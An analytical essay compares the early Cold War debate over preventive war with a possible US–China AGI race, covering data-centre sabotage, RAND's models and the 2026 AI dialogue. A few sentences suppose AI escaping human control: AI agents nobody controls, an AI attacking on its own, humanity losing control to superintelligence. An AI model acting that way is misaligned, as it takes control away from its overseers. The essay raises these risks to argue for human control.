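Nobody could measure q. RAND distinguishes between uncertainty about an enemy's present plans, which better intelligence can reduce, and uncertainty about a future that is still open. LeMay mostly faced the first kind when he asked for warning of a Soviet attack. Radford was guessing what Soviet leaders would do five years later. They had probably not decided themselves, so even perfect intelligence could not have settled the question.

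People at the time tended to think war was likely. Gavin recalls that after 1945 most responsible people expected a third world war, far worse than the first two. Someone who shared that expectation and accepted the figures in the example would have had a case for attacking. The two presidents disagreed with the advocates of preventive war more about how likely war was than about the arithmetic.

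The chance of war also depends on what the leader does while he waits. Threats can raise it, and the Planning Board warned in 1954 that Moscow might attack if it expected an American attack. Holding q fixed therefore makes an ultimatum look safer than it is.

The formula compares attacking now with never attacking, but a president could wait a year and reconsider. The American lead in warheads went from 12 to 1 at the end of 1953 to 14 to 1 a year later, so by that measure waiting did little harm. The Soviets gained some 30 warheads in that time, which made an attack more dangerous. But events during the year could also change the forecast, as Stalin's death had in March 1953. Advocates of preventive war could fairly object that a president who reasons like this every year will wait until the lead is gone.

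Morality can affect the decision in two ways. A president may count the wrong of starting a war as part of c1, in which case a large enough danger will outweigh it. Or he may treat preventive war as forbidden and never make the calculation. Truman's address reads like a prohibition, while Eisenhower weighs one duty against another in his memorandum. It also matters whose deaths a president counts. In 1954, the likely death toll of an early war looked fairly low if he counted only Americans, but hydrogen bombs made it horrifying if he also counted Soviet civilians.

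### How historians and theorists disagree

Scholars disagree about how seriously the United States considered preventive war. *Historical Trends on Preemption* finds no serious American consideration of it between 1945 and 1949. Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars had realised, according to Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012) in *The Cold War and After*, a set of reviews of his essays. Betts praises Trachtenberg for admitting that his own research had proved his earlier view wrong.

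Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different years. Buhite and Hamel (1990), in *War for Peace*, cover 1945 to 1955. That is the better choice because six of the eight cases in the table date from after the first Soviet test. *Historical Trends on Preemption* replies that by many analyses it was too late for a preventive war once London or New York was open to attack. That objection is reasonable for London, but Soviet bombers had no good way of reaching New York until well into the 1950s, so American officers could still believe for several years that they would win with bearable damage to their own country.

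The strength of the evidence also depends on how preventive war is defined. Betts thinks Trachtenberg makes too little of the difference between preemptive and preventive war, and sounds a bit too sympathetic to the reasoning behind preventive war. Counting LeMay's plans as preventive makes the impulse look strong and lasting, but they should mostly count as preemptive, which limits the evidence to a smaller group of people and shorter episodes. Jost Dülffer, another reviewer, regards even preemption against the Soviet Union as a secondary option that never materialised.

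Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War*, explains such wars through changes in relative power. Wei Zongyou (韦宗友, 2002) writes in a Chinese review, *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读*, that Copeland leaves out causes that are fleeting or hard to pin down because he wants to account for major wars throughout history. He can include power because every state watches its own position, but his approach would presumably exclude American scruples a few years after Pearl Harbor.

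Copeland's approach explains well why the idea of preventive war kept coming back. Symington, Radford and the Advance Study Group had different jobs and served at different times, but all reasoned from a forecast of Soviet strength. The approach explains less well why the forecasts never led to war. The best reply is that American leaders thought they could slow the decline by rearming, as NSC-68 proposed. Power would then explain both the temptation and the refusal, but only in combination with leaders' belief that rearming would work, which is harder to observe than a warhead count.

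In *Rethinking the Bomb*, Gavin argues more broadly that the United States has always resisted the limits nuclear weapons place on its freedom of action and has tried to escape being vulnerable to them. Sometimes it sought superiority and planned to use the weapons early. At other times it stressed how repugnant they were and urged other states to do without them. For about fifteen years after losing its monopoly, it worked hard to have far more deliverable weapons than anyone else. Refusing a preventive war therefore did not mean accepting Soviet equality. Truman rejected such a war and announced a near doubling of the armed forces in the same radio address.

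This also fits Eisenhower's policy, since he banned preventive war but kept the plans to strike first on warning. But if building weapons and renouncing them both serve the same goal, almost any decision will fit the theory, and an American attack in 1954 would have fitted it at least as well as the refusal did.

Gavin mainly criticizes scholars who believe in a "nuclear revolution", the theory that superiority means very little once a state has a handful of weapons that can survive an attack. If Eisenhower's advisers had believed this, they would have seen no lead worth fighting to preserve. Radford and Dulles plainly did not believe it. The theory may help explain why the refusal turned out well, but it does not describe well what the people involved were thinking.

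Some writers treat the outcome as proof that the refusal was right. An extract from *Ethical Realism* in VPM's *Book Excerpt* (2006) says that history has "demolished" the supporters of preventive war, because the Soviet Union was always weaker than it seemed and eventually collapsed on its own. Its collapse without a war is strong evidence against anyone who thought a later war was certain, but weaker evidence against someone who put the chance at 40 per cent, since peace was still the likelier result on that estimate. *Historical Trends on Preemption* adds that the verdict could still change. A preventive war will look criminally unnecessary if nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war again by 2045, but if more cities are destroyed before then, people may wish that someone had forced the Baruch Plan on Moscow in the 1940s.

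### What the evidence cannot settle

The reasons officials gave may not have been their real reasons. Truman was reassuring allies and enemies when he called preventive war a weapon of dictators. Dulles was trying to persuade military men, so he had good reason to talk about Soviet bombs and leave out ethics. The officers Gentile describes were cryptic about striking first, and their opponents may have chosen their words just as carefully.

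Eisenhower's intentions are especially hard to determine because his policy depended on threats. If he had privately decided never to use atomic weapons, he would have had to hide that decision from nearly everyone. Evan Thomas argues in *Ike's Bluff* that Eisenhower kept the peace by threatening all-out war. According to The National Interest's *Gambling with the Fate of the World*, Thomas admits he does not know whether Eisenhower was bluffing.

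Different kinds of evidence also support different conclusions. In *Rethinking the Bomb*, Gavin separates what strategists wrote, what governments said in public, what the armed forces planned and what presidents decided. A historian could conclude from Truman's speeches that the United States never struck first, and from SAC's target lists that it was preparing to do so.

Truman and Eisenhower may not have had one settled reason for refusing preventive war. Jervis is wary of accounts that fit a leader's scattered acts into a coherent whole, because leaders often improvise and follow contradictory policies. Both presidents contradicted their public statements, Truman in an unsent ultimatum of 1952 and Eisenhower in a memorandum of 1953.

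An event that never happened is also harder to explain than one that did. Gavin, writing about the absence of a thermonuclear war, calls explaining why something did not happen "a methodological nightmare", and the same problem applies here. In 1948 Truman lacked enough bombs, reliable bases, a way to protect Western Europe and any wish to kill civilians on a large scale. If any one of these reasons had been absent, he would probably still have refused, so nobody can show that one of them was decisive.

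The eight cases allow a few partial tests of why the presidents refused. The United States continued to hold back after the shortage of bombs had ended. It also held back in December 1950, when Truman feared that a world war had begun, and in September 1953, despite Eisenhower's own argument about duty. The cases don't allow a test of whether Western Europe's vulnerability mattered, because Western Europe was never safe when either president had to decide.

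## Lessons for a state whose AI lead is expected to erode

The United States again leads in a technology that many people expect to change the balance of power, and it again expects a rival, now China, to catch up. The people who worry most are thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a capable human, and superintelligence, which would do them far better than any human.

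Either the leader or the follower could start a preventive war over AI because it expected to be weaker later. The leader could attack to keep its lead, as Orvil Anderson wanted to do in 1950, or the follower could attack before the leader became strong enough to dominate it. Writers on AI often merge these two cases, but the American debate of 1945 to 1955 was about what a leader should do. A parallel for the follower would be a Soviet attempt to wreck the Manhattan Project before the first atomic test in July 1945. Stalin had spies inside the project, but he used them to copy the bomb.

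### Threatening the leader

In 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed a "superintelligence strategy" with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. They argue that a country on the verge of superintelligence would frighten its rivals so much that they might sabotage its project. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* gives an example in which China is ahead and the United States threatens cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI. If every government expected such a response, none would try to get superintelligence alone. They call the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

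When the American atomic monopoly ended in 1949, the Soviets had tested one bomb. At the end of that year they had one or two more, while the United States had about 235. The Time essay is therefore wrong to say that the monopoly lasted roughly four years "before Soviet scientists achieved parity". The mistake matters because it leaves out the years of American superiority between the monopoly and a stable balance, when Anderson, Symington and the Advance Study Group made their proposals. If AI follows the same course, the leader will be most tempted to attack after the follower has shown that it can build a comparable system, but before it can use that system to do the leader serious harm.

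The essay also calls the threatened sabotage "preemptive". It would be preventive by the usual definition, because a country training a powerful AI system has not begun an attack.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the proposal by arguing that states cannot trust a rival's promises. For instance, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. This point is sound, and Americans in the 1940s gave little weight to a rising Soviet Union's promises for the same reason. But it also applies to the sabotage, because a country whose data centres have just failed has only the attacker's word that the attack will stop there.

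*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the idea compelling but treats it as a threat of preventive war, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Cyberattacks are also awkward to use as a deterrent, because a government has to prove that it can carry out the attack without revealing how. The Soviets could know all about SAC's bombers and still fear them, but a secret flaw in a data centre's software becomes useless to an attacker once the owner finds and fixes it.

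The threat also requires the follower to believe that the leader is about to build something dangerous. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American AI development closely, and doubts that American companies' security is good enough to prevent this. But it adds that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If they keep doubting it, Beijing may have no reason to sabotage an American project even when it could.

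### RAND's account of preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 working paper by Burdette and Demelash, asked whether AGI could tempt states into war. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* develops the same argument and applies it to three scenarios. It finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If that is right, the American case of 1945 to 1955 is a better guide than the sabotage proposal to where the danger lies.

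Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the paper's four main variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025): the kind of power shift a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether it thinks a conflict is coming anyway. These are close to the terms in the last section's formula for preventive war, and the table applies them to 1950 and to the present.

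| Variable | United States and Soviet Union, 1950 | United States and China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Within about four years, Soviet bombs could cripple the United States | Disputed, because nobody knows what AGI would be worth militarily |
| Effectiveness of an attack | Planners could not find the Soviet atomic plants | Data centres are easy to find, but models are easy to copy |
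| Cost of an attack | Probable loss of Western Europe | Possible nuclear war, though sabotage might stop short of it |
| Belief in a later conflict | Advocates expected one, while Truman usually doubted it | Both governments say that they can manage their rivalry |

According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the first country to build it will keep its advantage. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that has fallen behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to fight.

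A lasting advantage gives the follower a strong reason to attack, but a leader that is sure of keeping its advantage can wait. The leader is most tempted to attack when its lead will shrink if it does nothing and a successful attack would make the lead permanent. In 1950 Anderson hoped an attack would secure something like a permanent lead, but the Harmon committee's findings suggest that it would not have done so.

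RAND's conclusion that war is unlikely is a judgement based on theory and earlier wars, because no state has yet had AGI. Clark points out that the paper implies a risk: officials who learn how powerful AI may become can prepare for it, but they may also become more willing to attack. NSC-68 raised a similar problem, because it was meant to frighten Washington into rearming but also argued against preventive war.

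Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more worried that a race would lead to war. Military AI would leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Governments would also find it hard to judge who was stronger, because AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Both sides might therefore go to war expecting to win. A country that races also risks losing the race or losing control of the AI.

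In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. A country with AGI would still need to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes prove unworkable. This weakens the case for either side to attack. But Stokes also wants Washington to rehearse when and how it might act against a Chinese AGI project. The options he wants officials to consider include military strikes on Chinese data centres.

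### A lead measured in months

American officials misjudged how long their atomic monopoly would last, some by more than a decade. The same mistake would matter more with AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that the American lead over China is a matter of months, so a forecast that is off by six months could be off by the entire lead. NSC-68's forecast was off by about eighteen months, but the United States was still far ahead.

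American analysts have better evidence about some Chinese models than the CIA had about Soviet bombs. CNAS (2026) notes that Chinese companies have recently released increasingly capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American laboratories can test these models as soon as they are released, but not the models that Chinese companies keep private, which are the ones that would matter in a race to AGI.

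A lead of a few months could still be large if AI improves fast enough. If some measure of ability doubles every four months, a country eight months ahead is four times as capable as its rival by that measure. If AI begins to speed up its own development and the doubling time falls to two months, the same eight-month lead makes the country sixteen times as capable.

A short lead also leaves little time to prepare. Truman could put off a confrontation in 1950 and rearm for two years while the United States stayed ahead. A president with an eight-month lead in AI would have to find the targets, consult allies and move forces in that time, or act with whatever was ready. That makes a large war less practical but sabotage more attractive, because intelligence agencies can prepare sabotage years in advance and carry it out quickly.

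### Destroying a programme that can be copied

In May 1949 the United States had roughly 170 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, but the Harmon committee still could not find the plants that the United States would have needed to destroy. Modern data centres are much easier to locate because they are huge, use as much electricity as a city, and are often announced by their owners. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. An attack could therefore do to China's largest data centres what Anderson had only claimed he could do to the Soviet atomic programme.

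But the lead gained by bombing a rival's AI facilities might not last. Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a copy in another building would survive the bombing. Researchers would also keep what they have learned. Suppose the United States leads by eight months and an attack sets China back a year, extending the lead to twenty months. If a Chinese spy steals the weights of the best American model six months later, most of that gain disappears, as long as China still has enough chips to run the model. The same could happen without spying if an American company publishes a similar model. Theft saved the Soviets less time because they still had to build reactors and produce plutonium after their spies obtained the bomb's design.

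China also has nuclear weapons, which it first tested in 1964. Truman could at least imagine stopping the Soviets from getting the bomb. An American attack on China's AI programme would leave China's nuclear missiles in place unless it also targeted them.

Some analysts worry that superintelligence would remove this obstacle by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that such methods could be defeated by countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Today's American lead in AI does not let the United States disarm China, so in this respect its position is closer to the "atomic plenty" that Radford feared than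 to the monopoly of 1948.

### Sabotage and retaliation

Truman had few ways to hurt the Soviet atomic programme without starting a war. A cyberattack that ruins a few months of a rival's AI training might kill nobody, and the attacker could deny it. In the earlier formula, sabotage greatly reduces the harm from acting now, so a leader can be less sure of a later conflict and still think sabotage worthwhile. It is the form of prevention a cautious government is most likely to try.

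A state that used sabotage would still be taking a considerable risk. If sabotage delays the rival by only a few months, the attacker has to strike again and again, each time against a better-defended target and an angrier government. The victim might also respond more violently. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, has warned that strikes on Chinese data centres could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He was talking about military strikes, but those would be the next option for a state whose sabotage had failed.

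The rival could also retaliate elsewhere, as the Soviet army could have done in Western Europe. Taiwan is the most obvious place. The Time essay calls American reliance on the island for AI chips "a glaring vulnerability". If China responded to an attack by blockading Taiwan or bombing its chip factories, the United States would lose the source of much of its advantage. Truman risked losing the Western European countries he wanted to protect, but American bomb production did not depend on them. The hostage argument may therefore be stronger for a leader in AI than it was in 1948.

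American data centres are also exposed. Most are in the United States, out of reach of the kind of strike Iran made in the Gulf, but a cyberattack could still hit them.

### After a successful attack

Eisenhower asked his officers in 1954 what they would do with a ruined Soviet Union. An attack on China's data centres would avoid the worst part of that problem. It would leave the country's government, factories and army intact, so the United States would not have to govern or feed anyone.

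After an attack, the United States would have to keep China from rebuilding. An angry Chinese government would probably put its next data centres underground or spread the work over many small ones. Without a settlement, Washington would have to watch for these and attack them for as long as it wanted to keep its monopoly, and eventually do the same to any other country that came close. It could stop only if AGI made it so strong that its rivals no longer mattered, and the CNAS report gives good reasons to doubt that this would happen quickly. Anyone who advocates attacking to preserve a lead therefore needs to explain how the country would use the extra months.

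### No agreed danger point

NSC-68 specified the danger as 200 Soviet bombs, but nobody has an equivalent number for AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few say that it has already arrived. The CNAS report warns that AGI might appear gradually, so that policymakers could not tell when one country had it and the other did not.

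This uncertainty could help keep the peace, since a president who cannot tell when the danger begins may never find a good moment to attack. It could also make an attack easier to justify at almost any time. An official who wanted to strike could pick whichever definition of the danger point China was about to meet, and his opponents would have no agreed figure to cite in reply.

A ban on preventive war would also be harder to apply to AI, because no one can say what the last step before superintelligence looks like. Eisenhower's ban still allowed a first strike on warning of a Soviet attack. A government could similarly forbid a war to preserve its AI lead but allow sabotage when a rival's superintelligence looked imminent. Without a clear way to judge what is imminent, that exception could permit the very attacks the ban was meant to prevent. For the ban to be useful, the government would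 have to specify whether it covered cyberattacks on data centres, and whether a training run could ever count as the start of an attack. I think a training run should never count, because the alternative is Anderson's definition of aggression, under which merely building a powerful force is an act of war.

Stokes also wants the United States to track the inputs to AGI and watch for "key performance thresholds" in advanced models. This is sensible as intelligence work, but a threshold that automatically raised the question of whether to attack would create the kind of pressure that Eisenhower's council avoided in 1953, when it chose continuous study over a triggered policy review.

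### Alternatives to force

As an alternative to preventive war, NSC-68 proposed a military buildup to stay ahead. That advice is harder to follow with AI. A larger stockpile of atomic bombs was dangerous, but the bombs could not pursue goals of their own. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI would encourage both countries to cut corners on safety, and that humanity might then lose control to systems far more intelligent than people. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a government races because it thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but that if it is right, its rivals have every reason to fight before it succeeds.

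Several researchers have used game theory to ask when two countries would both hold back. RAND has modelled the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the benefits of being first and the risks of getting there. The basic problem is a prisoner's dilemma. In an example with invented numbers, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3.

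In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that both countries share, such as losing control of AI, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. In the example, if each country that races adds a danger worth −2 to both, racing alone brings 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from holding back together. If the other country races, joining it brings 1 − 4 = −3, while holding back brings −2. Each country then prefers to hold back whatever the other does. But a government that thinks the warnings are exaggerated will still use the original payoffs and race.

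Export controls can slow a rival without attacking it. Schmidt and his co-authors would track AI chips almost as closely as uranium. The United States tried to corner the world's uranium in the 1940s, but the Soviets found their own. Advanced chips are much harder to produce than uranium ore, so controls on them may work for longer. The IAPS analysis raises the possibility that controls could also push China towards methods that need fewer chips.

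A country can also make itself a less attractive target. RAND's paper on preventive attack suggests "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that no single strike could stop the work. SAC dispersed its bombers for much the same reason. RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, develops this idea. It aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, by making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons. This probably suits a state with a shrinking lead better than any of the alternatives, because it remains useful after the lead has gone. But China could take the same precautions, and a follower safe from sabotage can catch up undisturbed. A government using this strategy would have to accept that risk, as Eisenhower accepted the growth of the Soviet arsenal.

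Stokes recommends that the United States also prepare to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first. Theft would be much safer than bombing and, judging by Stalin's experience, more useful.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

An agreement to limit AI would deal with the problem more directly, but it would need inspections at least as intrusive as those in the Baruch Plan. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a paper from early June, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of such an agreement. Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed AI in Beijing the month before and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

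In September the United States and China went somewhat further at a summit in Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In a speech on 10 November, he added the testing of advanced models before their release to the possible topics (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

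Most of these are dangers to both countries, so they are a reasonable place to start. A promise not to attack each other's data centres would do more to avert a preventive war, but neither side could easily verify that the other was not preparing a cyberattack.

The incident channel could help with false warnings. If a large Chinese data centre suddenly failed, Beijing would have to decide whether the cause was an accident, an American attack or an attack by an AI system acting on its own. A quick and believable message from Washington might stop Beijing from retaliating for an attack the Americans had not made. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

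Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts. A rule requiring human involvement would stop a machine from starting a war by itself, but it would not give people more time to judge a warning.

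On the same day, Trump said in a speech to the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the United States and China were still arguing about American limits on advanced chip sales.

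Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, and the agreement on military decisions suggests it did. It is unclear whether officials held the separate session promised for November. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in December.
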